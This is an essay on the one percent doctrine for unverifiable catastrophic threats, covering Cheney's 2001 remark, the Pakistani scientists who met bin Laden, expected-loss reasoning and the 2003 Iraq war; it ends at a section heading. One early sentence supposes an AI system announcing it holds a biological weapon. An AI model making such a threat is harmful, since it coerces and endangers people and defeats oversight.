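# The One Percent Doctrine and Acting on Catastrophic Threats That Cannot Be Verified

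## The briefing of November 2001 and the rule that came out of it

The one percent doctrine is a principle for responding to threats of mass destruction. The journalist Ron Suskind, who named a book after it, attributed it to Dick Cheney, US Vice President from 2001 to 2009. On 11 September 2001, al-Qaeda killed almost 3,000 people in New York, Washington and Pennsylvania. According to Suskind, Cheney told a White House meeting that November that if there was a one percent chance of al-Qaeda getting help with a nuclear weapon, the government should respond as though it were certain.

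The doctrine is one answer to a problem that governments have faced many times, which is how to respond to someone who may have a terrible weapon, or says he does. The threat is unverifiable, meaning that the government cannot find out whether it is real before it has to decide. Waiting risks a false negative, which is a failure to act on a real threat, while acting risks a false positive, which is a response, sometimes a war, to a threat that never existed. The decision is harder when the main evidence is the threatener's own word, because people bluff about having a weapon or being ready to use it. A government would face the same choice if an AI system announced that it had a biological weapon.

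### What Cheney heard

George Tenet, the director of the CIA, gave the briefing in the White House Situation Room to Cheney, Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, and staff from the CIA and the National Security Council. Suskind gives no exact date. According to his *The Untold Story of al-Qaeda's Plot to Attack the Subway*, the agency had reports that Osama bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, had met a radical Pakistani nuclear scientist around a campfire in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan.

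The scientist was Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood. *Pakistani Nuclear Scientists* (Albright and Higgins, 2002) gives the fullest public account of him. He had worked on the secret centrifuge programme that eventually produced Pakistan's bomb-grade uranium, and he later designed the Khushab reactor, which can make enough plutonium for two or three weapons a year. He also believed that sunspots had influenced the French Revolution and that djinn, the beings of fire in the Quran, might solve the energy crisis. More importantly, he called Pakistan's nuclear capability the property of the whole Muslim community. He left the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission in 1999, by one account in protest at a treaty banning nuclear tests and by another because his superiors wanted him away from the reactor.

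In June 2000 Mahmood and Chaudiri Abdul Majeed, a colleague and expert on nuclear fuels, founded Umma Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), a charity for rebuilding Afghanistan. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that sheltered al-Qaeda, then ruled most of the country. Some of the charity's work was real. It supplied schoolbooks, and by May 2001 its flour mill was four-fifths built. *Ummah Tamir-e-Nau* (Crenshaw and Robinson, 2025) nevertheless describes the charity as a front through which Mahmood helped the Taliban and al-Qaeda.

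Mahmood's talks with bin Laden are known only from second-hand accounts. Pakistani officials told the Washington Post, in reports collected by Albright and Higgins, that the two scientists met bin Laden, al-Zawahiri and two other al-Qaeda men over two or three days in August 2001. The officials placed the talks in a compound in Kabul, so the campfire setting is uncertain, unless there was more than one meeting. Bin Laden said that he had, or could get, radiological material from an Uzbek militant group. The scientists told him that nobody could make a nuclear weapon out of it. Mahmood also drew a very rough sketch of a bomb. When he explained that producing the material for one would take an enormous industry, bin Laden asked what would happen if he already had the material.

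A sketch like that is weak evidence that a group is close to building a bomb, since a group far from one would want a drawing too. The general idea of a crude fission bomb had been public for decades. Most groups can't build one because they lack the fissile material, either plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and Albright and Higgins judged that al-Qaeda would have had to get it from abroad for many years to come.

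The meeting was better evidence of intent and of a channel to nuclear expertise. Mahmood had run a large project that depended on illicit imports, and he knew people in the Pakistani programme who could do what he couldn't. Albright and Higgins thought he had probably told al-Qaeda the order of the steps, the equipment needed and the likely suppliers. Insiders had made this sort of difference before. The Institute for Science and International Security recalled that in the late 1980s German specialists who bore grudges against their employers or wanted money had supplied Iraq's secret programme with centrifuge components and classified information. There had also been an earlier sign of al-Qaeda's interest. A former member, Jamal al-Fadl, had testified in an American court that he tried to help bin Laden buy uranium in Sudan in late 1993 or early 1994, though McCloud and Osborne (2008), in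 *WMD Terrorism and Bin Laden*, cautioned that the story depended on his credibility.

On 8 November 2001, a month into the American bombing of Afghanistan, bin Laden told the Pakistani journalist Hamid Mir that al-Qaeda might reply in kind if America used chemical or nuclear weapons against it. "We have the weapons as deterrent," he said. Mir later reported that al-Zawahiri had boasted of buying suitcase bombs through contacts in Moscow and Central Asia. Al-Qaeda could easily make such claims, and had every reason to do so whether or not it owned a deterrent. The report about Mahmood was a different sort of evidence, because it described a meeting with a bomb engineer that al-Qaeda had every reason to hide. The American campaign continued, and Kabul fell five days after the interview.

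### The wording, and how far to trust it

The public knows Cheney's answer to the briefing mainly through Suskind, a former Wall Street Journal reporter whose book *The One Percent Doctrine* appeared in 2006. Cheney first remarked that the country faced a "low-probability, high-impact event" and needed a new way of dealing with it. By the end of the briefing, he had decided that if there was a one percent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda to build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...". In the passage that Suskind read aloud for PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Cheney also said that the question was not one of "finding a preponderance of evidence". That phrase comes from American civil law, where it means more likely than not, so Cheney's words, read literally, lowered the threshold from just over fifty percent to one percent.

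Suskind told Democracy Now! that he had more than a hundred sources across the government. He declined to name them and cautioned against assuming that Tenet was the main one. His account therefore names no one, including Cheney and Rice, as a source for the quotation. Tenet, who gave the briefing, recalled in his 2007 memoir that Cheney had said something close to this, that the CIA should pursue the lead as if it were true. He complained that people had misread the remark as permission to do without evidence. Officials also contradicted other parts of Suskind's book, including how near al-Qaeda had come to a gas attack on the New York subway, so it seems wise to treat the exact words as reported speech.

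The difference between the two versions matters because pursuing a lead as if it were true means using analysts, agents and diplomatic favours to investigate it, while treating it as a certainty "in terms of our response" could mean anything up to an attack.

Suskind's paraphrases also widen the rule's scope. The sentence in the book is about Pakistani scientists and a nuclear weapon, but he described it to Democracy Now! as a one percent chance that terrorists had received weapons of mass destruction of any kind. He told The American Prospect that the doctrine made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power, and he thought it had guided policy for years, through the invasion of Iraq and beyond. These are Suskind's interpretations, and the general doctrine that people argue about comes at least as much from them as from Cheney. Taken literally, one percent is also a stricter test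 than mere suspicion, because an official has to estimate the probability of a threat before he can say it meets the threshold.

### What became of the scientists

Before Cheney spoke, Pakistan had already detained Mahmood, Majeed and other directors of UTN, on 23 October 2001, at American request. Five days later, official sources told Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, that the security agencies had cleared Mahmood and released him. The authorities detained him again in November. Tenet flew to Islamabad to press the case with Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, who at first replied that men in caves could not do this sort of thing but agreed within the hour to act.

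After Kabul fell on 13 November, journalists and coalition forces searched UTN's houses. Albright and Higgins relate that they found documents on anthrax, boxes of gas masks, a dismantled rocket and a whiteboard covered with drawings that seemed to show how a high-altitude balloon could spread anthrax or cyanide. A small bag of white powder on the floor evidently held no biological agent. The White House said that searches had also found papers on the basic physics of nuclear weapons. Faced with this evidence, Mahmood and Majeed changed their story and admitted to long discussions with al-Qaeda about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. On 20 December President George W. Bush added UTN and three of its directors to the American list of supporters of terrorism and froze their assets, and the United Nations Security Council followed.

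Pakistan never put the men on trial. Its officials concluded that the two had broken their oath of secrecy, but feared that a trial would be embarrassing and might reveal secrets. In January 2002 they settled for something close to house arrest.

The questioning never produced an agreed account of the meetings. Mahmood failed half a dozen lie-detector tests and blamed his blood pressure. He told Dawn that he had gone to bin Laden only to raise money for a technical college in Kabul. His son told the Associated Press that, as far as he knew, his father had never discussed nuclear technology with bin Laden (Fox News, *Pakistani Nuke Scientist Met With Bin Laden, Son Says*). In another Associated Press interview, the son said that bin Laden had asked outright for help with a bomb and that his father had refused (Lawrence Journal-World, *Bin Laden sought Pakistani's help to make nuclear weapons*).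 Investigators had the suspects in custody, months to work and free access to their offices, but they still could not say for certain what the scientists had handed over.

Albright and Higgins concluded that al-Qaeda's nuclear programme in 2001 was "rather primitive" and that the scientists had not given it the means to build a weapon, even if it had acquired the fissile material. Bin Laden very likely mistook radioactive waste for bomb material. Judging by everything that has come out since, he was bluffing when he claimed to have a nuclear deterrent.

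The biological side was more serious. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen writes in *Al Qaeda Weapons of Mass Destruction Threat* that al-Zawahiri personally ran a sophisticated anthrax project in parallel with the nuclear one. Mowatt-Larssen had led the American effort after September 2001 to find out what al-Qaeda possessed, so he knew the files, but he also had a professional stake in the threat. In December 2001 Pakistan arrested Rauf Ahmed, a government biologist who had set up a laboratory for al-Zawahiri in Kandahar, and recovered much of its equipment. The weapon that Cheney feared did not exist, but the laboratory is evidence that al-Qaeda wanted such weapons, so the November alarm was not simply a false positive.

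### The doctrine beside the expected-loss rule

The one percent doctrine is a threshold rule. Once the estimated probability of a threat passes a fixed level, here one percent, the government makes its full response, regardless of the cost. An insurer or an engineer would instead compare the cost of a precaution with the loss it prevents on average.

Four quantities are enough:

- p is the probability that the threat is real and that the attack will happen if nobody responds.
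- L is the loss if it does.
- q is the share of the risk that the response removes, from 0 for a useless response to 1 for a perfect one.
- C is the full cost of responding, including any countervailing risk, that is, any new danger that the response itself creates.

The response saves q × L if the threat is real and nothing if it is not, so on average it saves p × q × L. The expected-loss rule tells a government to respond only when

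p × q × L > C.

Dividing both sides by q × L gives the break-even probability, at which the response is worth exactly what it costs:

break-even p = C ÷ (q × L).

Suppose a nuclear attack on a city would cost 10 trillion dollars, counting lives, and a large military operation would halve the risk for 500 billion dollars. (The figures are invented, and only their proportions matter.) The operation would save 5 trillion dollars if the threat were real, so it breaks even when the probability of the threat is 500 billion divided by 5 trillion, or 10%. At a probability of 1%, the expected saving is 50 billion dollars, a tenth of the operation's price, but under the doctrine the government goes ahead anyway.

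Suppose another response would also halve the risk but cost only 10 billion dollars. The break-even probability then falls to 0.2%. At a probability of 0.5%, the expected saving is 25 billion dollars, so a government following the expected-loss rule would pay the 10 billion. The doctrine gives it no reason to, because 0.5% is below its 1% threshold.

| Probability of the threat | Expected saving | Expected-loss rule, response costing $500 billion | Expected-loss rule, response costing $10 billion | One percent doctrine |
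|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $5 billion | Do not respond | Do not respond | No instruction |
| 0.5% | $25 billion | Do not respond | Respond | No instruction |
| 1% | $50 billion | Do not respond | Respond | Respond in full |
| 20% | $1 trillion | Respond | Respond | Respond in full |

So the doctrine can be too aggressive or too relaxed, depending on how much the response costs. In this example, the two rules set the same threshold only when the response costs 50 billion dollars.

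The rule also errs by treating a one percent chance as a certainty, which amounts to putting p = 1 into the formula. The response then seems to save 5 trillion dollars instead of 50 billion, and a government that believed this would be willing to spend up to 5 trillion, a hundred times what the true odds justify.

This might be tolerable if such threats came once in a lifetime, but in the autumn of 2001 they arrived constantly. Envelopes of anthrax had just killed five people, and in October a CIA source known as Dragonfire had reported a nuclear bomb in New York. If a hundred separate reports each had a one percent chance of being true, on average one would be real and ninety-nine would be false positives. Using the 500-billion-dollar response every time would cost 50 trillion dollars and save 5 trillion. Using the 10-billion-dollar response would cost 1 trillion and save the same 5 trillion,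 which is well worth it even with the false positives.

The weak point of the expected-loss rule is p. There is no record of past nuclear attacks by terrorists from which to calculate a frequency, and analysts who read the same file might honestly estimate p at 1% or 20%. The rule would reject the expensive response at 1% and support it at 20%. Asking only whether p has reached 1%, as the doctrine does, doesn't remove this difficulty. The doctrine's decision depends entirely on that threshold, and telling 1% from half a percent is, if anything, harder than telling 1% from 20%.

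The response to the Mahmood affair could be justified without the doctrine, because it cost too little to require treating the threat as certain. Pakistan detained a handful of men, the director of the CIA flew to Islamabad, and several governments froze some bank accounts. If these steps cost 10 million dollars and removed only a tenth of the risk of a 10-trillion-dollar loss, they were worth taking as long as the probability of that loss was above one in 100,000.

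### The case for the doctrine

Defenders of the doctrine can reply that this arithmetic depends on sensible estimates from a competent intelligence service, and that Cheney had good reason in November 2001 to doubt his own. The service had just missed the largest terrorist attack in history. The official verdict was less damning than people remember. An essay in the CIA's *Reflections on Readings 911* notes that the 9/11 Commission's report never uses the phrase "intelligence failure" and refers to missed opportunities. But the defence doesn't depend on whether the service was to blame. Mowatt-Larssen argues that analysts applying conventional wisdom to the September plot would probably have concluded that it could never happen, because it was too elaborate and its weapons too strange. He adds that analysts of this kind of terrorism tend to treat an absence of information as an absence of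 threat. If that is right, their estimates are biased downward for the threats that would cause the largest losses, and a threat rated at 1% may be much more likely than that.

He also acknowledges that al-Qaeda's talk of terrible weapons may have been bluster to keep up its followers' spirits, or a ruse to distract from another plan.

The second argument is that proof may come too late. "We cannot wait for the final proof," Bush said later, in a speech that Michigan Public (2007) replayed, because the proof might come as a mushroom cloud. He was speaking of Iraq, where the premise was wrong, but the reasoning does not depend on that case. Some facts come to light only after an attack or a forcible response. Much of the most incriminating evidence about UTN, for example, was in houses in Kabul that investigators could enter because an army had taken the city. Albright and Higgins note that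 the outside world knew nothing of many of al-Qaeda's nuclear activities until the Taliban fell, and they believed that without the September attacks UTN would probably have gone on to give extensive help. A government that insisted on proof in August 2001 would have waited while the programme grew.

Still, this argument supports a low threshold for action when delay is dangerous, and the expected-loss rule can account for it. The government should wait a month if doing so would bring better evidence at little risk, but if the weapon might go off during that month, the calculation should include the expected loss from waiting. The argument does not require the government to ignore the downsides of the response.

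The doctrine is most persuasive as a response to the way officials handle small probabilities, which the formula cannot correct. People in large organisations tend to treat a small probability as zero, especially when the event has never happened and preparing for it would be a nuisance. The economist Thomas Schelling had warned in 1962, in his preface to a history of Pearl Harbor, that planners mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. In the Mahmood affair, a senior member of Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission put the chance that the scientists had given the Taliban nuclear arms at "zero-less than zero". Musharraf, by Tenet's account, felt confident about UTN because his best nuclear expert, Abdul Qadeer Khan, who was then running a black market in nuclear technology, had reassured him.

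Given habits like these, "treat it as a certainty" may work better as an order than as a calculation. A vice president who asks the agencies to give a one percent threat one percent of their attention will probably get none. If he tells them to act as if the threat were real, they will send someone to Islamabad. This is close to how Tenet understood the remark, and there is little to object to in that reading, because investigating takes few resources and the order commits nobody to an attack. The rule becomes a problem when it is used to decide whether to go to war, because exaggerating the probability of a threat a hundredfold also exaggerates the losses worth accepting to prevent it by as much.

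Defenders can also point to the circumstances. Suskind himself told Democracy Now! that many people would ask what choice Cheney had in that room, two months after the attacks, when everyone expected a second wave. His complaint was that by 2006 the government had had five years to gather evidence and reconsider, and as far as he could find, nobody had corrected the rule.

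## The Iraq war of 2003

On 20 March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to end weapons programmes that its ruler, Saddam Hussein, had abandoned years before. Suskind presents the invasion as an application of the one percent doctrine, and the war has since become the standard argument against the doctrine. The public record only partly supports him, because officials reasoned about Iraq in ways that resemble Cheney's remark but rarely claimed to be acting on a small chance.

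### The case for acting early

In September 2002 the Bush administration published a new National Security Strategy. Its fifth chapter, *Prevent Our Enemies from Threatening Us, Our Allies, and Our Friends*, dealt with weapons of mass destruction in the hands of terrorists and "rogue states", among them Iraq and North Korea. International lawyers had long accepted that a country may strike first if an attack is imminent, and they usually looked for a visible sign, such as an army massing at the border. The administration wanted to broaden this idea because terrorists and rogue states could hide their weapons and use them without warning. It also doubted that the threat of retaliation would deter leaders who risked their own people's lives. It argued that the case for acting first grew stronger as the threat grew, "even if uncertainty remains as to the time and place of the enemy's attack".

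Lawyers call a strike against an imminent attack preemptive, and a war against a more distant danger preventive. Iraq was not about to attack anyone, so a war against it would be preventive, although the administration called it preemptive. James Steinberg, who had been deputy national security adviser to President Bill Clinton, lists three precedents in *Preventive Force in US National Security Strategy* (Steinberg, 2005): Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, an American threat against North Korea's nuclear facilities in 1994 and the American attack on a Sudanese chemical plant in 1998. He thought the new step in 2002 was announcing the practice as a formal doctrine.

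The strategy is more cautious than Cheney's rule. It mentions uncertainty about when and where an enemy will attack, but not about whether he has the weapons. The administration also promised that it would not use force against every emerging threat and would weigh the consequences before acting. Most of the strategy is consistent with the expected-loss rule. But PBS's *White House Sends National Security Strategy to Congress* (2002) noted on the day of publication that the doctrine would support the campaign for possible military action against Saddam.

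Bush made the case to the public on 7 October, in the week that Congress voted on the use of force. In *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio*, Bush (2002) said without qualification that Iraq "possesses and produces chemical and biological weapons". Much of his evidence was old. In 1995, after the head of its military industries defected, Iraq had admitted to making more than 30,000 litres of anthrax and other biological agents. United Nations inspectors thought the real quantity was two to four times as large, and nobody had accounted for it since.

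Bush's line about the smoking gun and the mushroom cloud concerned Iraq's nuclear programme. He admitted that he did not know how close Iraq was to a bomb, and he treated this ignorance as a reason to act. He recalled that before the Gulf War of 1991 the best intelligence had put Iraq eight to ten years away from a weapon, but inspectors later learned that it would probably have had one by 1993. He concluded that Americans had "every reason to assume the worst" and that waiting was the riskiest option.

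### The October estimate and its dissents

Congress had little to check these claims against. American intelligence agencies had never written a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons alone. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recounts in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate* that senators asked for one only in September 2002, after the debate about war had begun. The agencies delivered it at the start of October.

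In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the National Intelligence Council judged with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. It judged with moderate confidence that Iraq did not yet have a nuclear weapon, but it thought Iraq would probably have one within the decade if nobody stopped it. Yet the Council conceded in the opening paragraphs, "We lack specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's WMD programs."

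Some agencies disagreed with parts of the estimate. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no compelling case that Iraq was making a comprehensive effort to build a nuclear weapon. Bush had said that Iraq tried to buy aluminium tubes for centrifuges, but the Energy Department, which knew more about centrifuges than anyone else in the government, thought the tubes were probably for something else. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing its drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents.

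On 4 October 2002 the CIA released an unclassified paper that was firmer than the classified estimate. The Senate committee, in *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, describes its key judgments as almost identical to the classified ones. But the classified text opens with "We judge that Iraq has continued" its programmes, while the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002) opens with "Iraq has continued", which presents an opinion as a fact. The public paper also left out the State Department's dissent. The administration released parts of the classified estimate in July 2003, and the Australian Parliament's *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document* marks each passage that the public had not seen before the war.

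### Who had to prove what

In the 1990s inspectors had to find weapons in Iraq, but by the winter of 2002 the American and British governments were arguing that Iraq had to prove it had none. The fullest study of this change is by the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern and the law professor Jonathan Wiener. *Precaution Against Terrorism* (Stern and Wiener, 2006) quotes Bush's press secretary, who said in December 2002 that "the burden of proof lies with Saddam Hussein". Colin Powell, the Secretary of State, built his February 2003 speech to the United Nations around the same point. Canada's foreign minister said the speech amounted to a transfer of the burden from the United States to Saddam.

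There were good reasons to demand that Iraq prove it had disarmed. Iraq had agreed to disarm under the 1991 ceasefire and had then deceived the inspectors for years. It also knew what weapons it had, which the inspectors did not, and it makes sense to ask for proof from whoever has the information.

It is hard to prove that something does not exist. Stern and Wiener point out that if Saddam had handed over some weapons, people would have suspected him of hiding more, and if he had said there were none, they would have accused him of stonewalling. He also had his own reasons for staying vague. When inspectors returned in late 2002 and found no weapons, American intelligence agencies were not persuaded that Iraq had none.

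The inspectors' failure to find weapons should have made analysts at least a little less confident that Iraq had them. Suppose an analyst thinks there is an 80% chance that Iraq has weapons, and that a round of inspections would find them half the time if they exist. Out of 100 countries like this, 80 have weapons and 20 don't. The inspectors find weapons in 40 of the 80, which leaves 40 countries with hidden weapons and 20 with none. The probability therefore falls from 80% to 67% after one round that finds nothing. If further rounds are independent of the first, it falls to 50% after the second and 33% after the third. An analyst who stays at 80% throughout must believe that the inspectors had no chance of finding anything, which would mean there was little reason to send them.

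Hans Blix, the chief inspector, complained afterwards that the administration had taken "unaccounted for" to mean "existing". This was the reverse of the mistake Mowatt-Larssen saw in terrorism analysts, who took an absence of information for an absence of threat. Failing to find a weapon is some evidence that it isn't there, and the evidence is stronger when people have searched hard and well.

Tony Blair, the British prime minister, had come to a similar view of the risk. He told the Butler review, the official inquiry into the intelligence, that he had worried about such weapons before September 2001, but that the attacks had changed his mindset: "you have to deal with this because otherwise the threat will grow". His government claimed in its dossier of 24 September 2002 that Iraqi forces could deploy chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes. Stern and Wiener cite the political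 theorist David Runciman, who recognised Blair's position as the precautionary principle. Under this principle, it is always better to err on the side of caution when the worst outcome is catastrophic, and those who play down the danger bear the burden of proof.

### What the inquiries found

The main premise of the war, that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, was a false positive. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for these weapons. It reported in 2004 that Iraq had essentially destroyed its stocks soon after the Gulf War and had closed its last biological weapons plant by 1996. The search officially ended in January 2005.

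Bush appointed a commission under Charles Robb, a former senator, and Laurence Silberman, a judge, to investigate the intelligence failure. It concluded in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" about Iraq's weapons. According to *Case Study*, the commission's chapter on Iraq, published by the U.S. Government Publishing Office, the agencies had estimated in October 2002 that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme and had biological weapons and mobile facilities for making them.

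The claim about mobile facilities came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. After seeking asylum in Germany, he told German intelligence that he had worked on trailers equipped to produce germs. The Germans passed on his reports but did not let the Americans question him before the war, and warnings about his reliability never reached Powell, who described the trailers to the United Nations. The commission judged Curveball a fabricator. In 2011 he told the *Guardian* that he had invented the story to help bring Saddam down.

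The agencies had no sources of their own on Iraq's weapons programmes after 1998. According to the Senate committee's report of 2004, they told their collectors to uncover Iraq's weapons activities, but never to find out whether there were any. They also did not use "red teams", groups of analysts who attack the prevailing view. The Butler review found much the same groupthink in London. The British dossier dropped caveats and stretched the evidence to its "outer limits". Its 45-minute claim was doubtful and had originally referred to battlefield weapons, but the dossier left out that qualification.

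The analysts' error is easier to understand in the light of their earlier ones. Stern and Wiener reproduce a list by the political scientist Peter Feaver of eleven cases, from the Soviet Union in 1949 to Libya in 2003, in which a weapons programme turned out to be more advanced than the agencies had thought. Then came the September attacks. Lord Butler's committee observed that the memory of past failures often leads intelligence services to overestimate the next threat. There is also a selfish motive. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, noticed that analysts who predict the worst become heroes if they are right, while nobody minds much if they are wrong. (After Iraq, some people minded.)

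This weakens one of the better arguments for the doctrine, that officials should act on low estimates because intelligence services underrate unfamiliar threats. That argument may have been right in August 2001. By October 2002, however, analysts had overcorrected and were overrating threats, so a vice president who adjusted their estimates upwards would have added to the error.

### Whether the doctrine caused the war

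Taken literally, the one percent doctrine was not needed to justify invading Iraq. Tenet told Bush that the case for finding weapons there was a "slam dunk", and Bush told the country that he knew Saddam had them. Someone who is 90% sure, which is enough for a civil court, does not need a rule for acting on a 1% chance. Some officials were surely less certain in private than in public. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, writing in the London Review of Books in 2008, guessed that the sincere ones might have put the odds at one in three or one in five, which is still far above 1%.

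However, for Iraq to be a danger to an American city, Saddam had not only to have weapons but also to use them against it or give them to someone who would. Bush said that Iraq "could decide on any given day" to arm a terrorist, but he did not say how likely this was. The National Intelligence Council had judged that Saddam was for the time being stopping short of terrorist attacks on the United States, for fear of giving Washington a stronger case for war. It also judged that if he became desperate, he might help Islamist terrorists carry out such an attack as a last act of revenge. If there was a 90% chance that he had weapons and a 1% chance that he would then pass them on, the probability of the whole threat was 0.9%. Suskind's argument is strongest here, because officials were nearly certain about the weapons and used this certainty in place of an estimate of how likely an attack was.

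The estimate also meant that an invasion was one of the few things likely to provoke the attack. An official following the doctrine has no reason to notice this, because he must treat the threat as certain before he has considered how his response will affect it.

The war also had motives that did not depend on how likely the threat was. In January 1998, almost four years before Cheney heard about the campfire, Clinton was urged to remove Saddam by a group that included Donald Rumsfeld and Paul Wolfowitz, later the two most senior officials at the Pentagon. Regime change became American policy that year. In Cincinnati, Bush also spoke of freeing the Iraqis and of the need to enforce United Nations resolutions. Wolfowitz told *Vanity Fair* in 2003 that the administration had settled on weapons of mass destruction because it was the one reason everyone could agree on. Waldron thought the real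 purpose was to show the world what happens to a regime that defies the United States. The political scientist Robert Jervis, whom Stern and Wiener quote, argued that even the inflated estimates described a danger too remote to justify the effort, and that the war made sense only as part of a plan to spread democracy in the Middle East.

The United States did not invade Pakistan or North Korea, although both were well past the doctrine's 1% threshold on any reading. Pakistan had nuclear weapons, two scientists who had met bin Laden, and a third who was selling centrifuge technology abroad. North Korea expelled international inspectors in December 2002 and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. Steinberg lists the lack of any forcible response to India's and Pakistan's nuclear weapons as one of the consistency problems that preventive force raises.

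Bush argued that Iraq was unique because, although other countries had terrible weapons, only Saddam combined them with a record of using chemical weapons, invading his neighbours and hating the United States. A defender could add that North Korea might have shelled Seoul if attacked, and that attacking Pakistan would have meant war with a nuclear power. These are good reasons for restraint, but the doctrine ignores the harm a response might cause. If the administration held back for these reasons, it was applying something closer to the expected-loss rule, and it applied that rule badly to Iraq.

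The doctrine probably did not cause the war, since men who had wanted to remove Saddam for years and believed he had weapons of mass destruction did not need it. But it did make the war easier to defend, because supporters could tell anyone who asked how likely an attack was that the odds didn't matter. Benjamin Friedman, then a doctoral candidate at MIT, argued in *The Terrible "Ifs"* (2008) that precautionary language usually has this effect. In his view, politicians are cautious about the risks they already wanted to fight and relaxed about others, and talk of uncertainty disguises this preference.

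### The price

Before the invasion, the administration avoided naming a figure for the war's cost but seemed to expect less than 100 billion dollars. Lawrence Lindsey, Bush's economic adviser, said publicly that the war might cost 100 to 200 billion, and apparently lost his job for it. In February 2003, Secretary of Defense Rumsfeld predicted that the war would last between six days and six months. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the first decade would cost between 99 billion dollars, for a short and successful war, and 1.9 trillion, for a long one that disrupted the oil market. He warned that such forecasts are usually too low.

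The Costs of War project at Brown University estimates that the United States had spent about $1.8 trillion on the wars in Iraq and Syria by 2023, or $2.9 trillion including veterans' future care until 2050. It also estimated that direct violence had killed between 281,000 and 315,000 people in Iraq, around two-thirds of them civilians. About 4,500 American soldiers died. The totals include the later war against Islamic State, which grew out of the insurgency, so not every death follows directly from the 2003 decision to invade. But the death tolls exclude people who died because hospitals, water supplies and sewers had failed.

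The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many people the war would kill. Stern and Wiener give the example of a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills 500,000 people, which comes to 5,000 expected deaths a year, or 100,000 over twenty years. The economists Steven Davis, Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel had forecast in March 2003 that the war would kill about 35,000 people over three decades. If that forecast had been right, a war that removed the whole risk would have been expected to save far more lives than it took. With the same 1% probability but the actual toll of roughly 300,000 deaths, it would have taken three lives for each one it was expected to save.

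Davis and his colleagues also expected the war to save 10,000 to 20,000 Iraqi lives a year, because Saddam would no longer be killing people. This was a serious argument, since he had killed a great many, but it depended on whatever followed him being peaceful.

### The war as precaution

The precautionary principle is a family of principles, mostly from environmental policy, about acting against grave harm before there is proof. Under the best-known version, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Stronger versions drop the condition about cost and require whoever runs the risky activity to prove it is safe.

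Stern and Wiener's main claim is that the Bush administration adopted the strong version for terrorism and Iraq. They compare two statements from 2002. Bush told cadets at West Point that "if we wait for threats to fully materialize, we will have waited too long". Margot Wallström, the European Union's environment commissioner, said that nobody who smells smoke waits for the house to burn down before tackling the cause. Yet each side wanted more certainty before acting on the other's concern. Bush cited scientific uncertainty as a reason to reject the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, while Joschka Fischer, the German foreign minister and a Green, asked for definite findings before anybody attacked Iraq.

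The French economist Olivier Godard objected that the comparison is unfair to the precautionary principle, because the European Commission's version requires proportionate, provisional measures and an analysis of costs and benefits. Stern and Wiener accept this. They criticize the version without those safeguards and propose adding them.

Their method is to compare everything a measure might do, which they call its full portfolio of risks. The measure is worth taking when

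reduction in the target risk + ancillary benefits > costs + countervailing risks.

This is the expected-loss rule with its hidden parts written out. The target risk is the one that the government set out to reduce, and ancillary benefits are other good effects, such as freeing Iraqis from Saddam. For Iraq, Stern and Wiener found a long list of countervailing risks:

- The invasion and occupation of a Muslim country could bring al-Qaeda new recruits.
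- A long war would tie down troops and attention that the United States might need for Iran or North Korea, both of which were closer to having the weapons.
- Other countries might disbelieve the next American warning, even if it was true.
- Governments that feared an American attack might hurry to build weapons, or strike first.
- Weapons, materials and experts could scatter in the chaos.

The last of these is the most awkward for the doctrine, since the purpose of the war was to keep such things away from terrorists. The danger would have been greatest if Saddam had had the weapons. As it was, about 380 tons of high explosives disappeared from a site after the International Atomic Energy Agency had warned the Americans to guard it. Satellite pictures showed that whole buildings full of precision equipment had gone.

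Finding weapons in Iraq would not by itself have shown that the war was justified, because attacking even a real threat can do more harm than it prevents. Public debate nearly always assumed that finding them would be enough.

The case for preventive war is strongest when the threat is growing. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, argued that the choice was between war now, when the costs might be significant, and war later, when they might be unimaginable. If Saddam was certain to get a bomb, an early war could have been the lesser evil even though he didn't have one yet. John Yoo, a law professor who had served in Bush's Justice Department, wanted to redefine the right of self-defence as a cost-benefit test, so that a country could act well before an attack if the expected harm was large enough. Stern and Wiener do not rule this out in principle, but they reply that Pollack's argument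 would allow attacks on countries that currently have no means of attacking anyone, based on guesses about their plans.

In 2004 a United Nations panel proposed a different check. It accepted that preventive force might sometimes be right, but held that only the Security Council should authorise it. If the Council refused, the panel reasoned, there would by definition be time to try something else. The panel assumed that the threat would not be imminent, but nobody can be sure of that when the threat cannot be verified, whatever the Council decides.

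Stern and Wiener want an office, perhaps within the National Security Council, to review counterterrorism measures, including wars. It would resemble the small White House office that checks the costs and benefits of major environmental and safety regulations and can send bad ones back. Supporters of early action will object that the country may not have time for analysis. Stern and Wiener answer that experts can work through many scenarios in advance and that urgent reviews can be short. They add that, in the case of Iraq, Bush and Blair themselves insisted that they had spent months on diplomacy.

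It is less clear that such an office would have stopped the war. Its staff would have worked for the president who wanted the war and started from the same mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons. They could have helped more in assessing the risks of going to war, since a competent reviewer would have asked what would happen if it lasted more than six months. Stern and Wiener also concede that the analysis should not bind the government, because an enemy who knew in advance when the government would hold back could exploit that knowledge.

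### Sunstein on simple precaution

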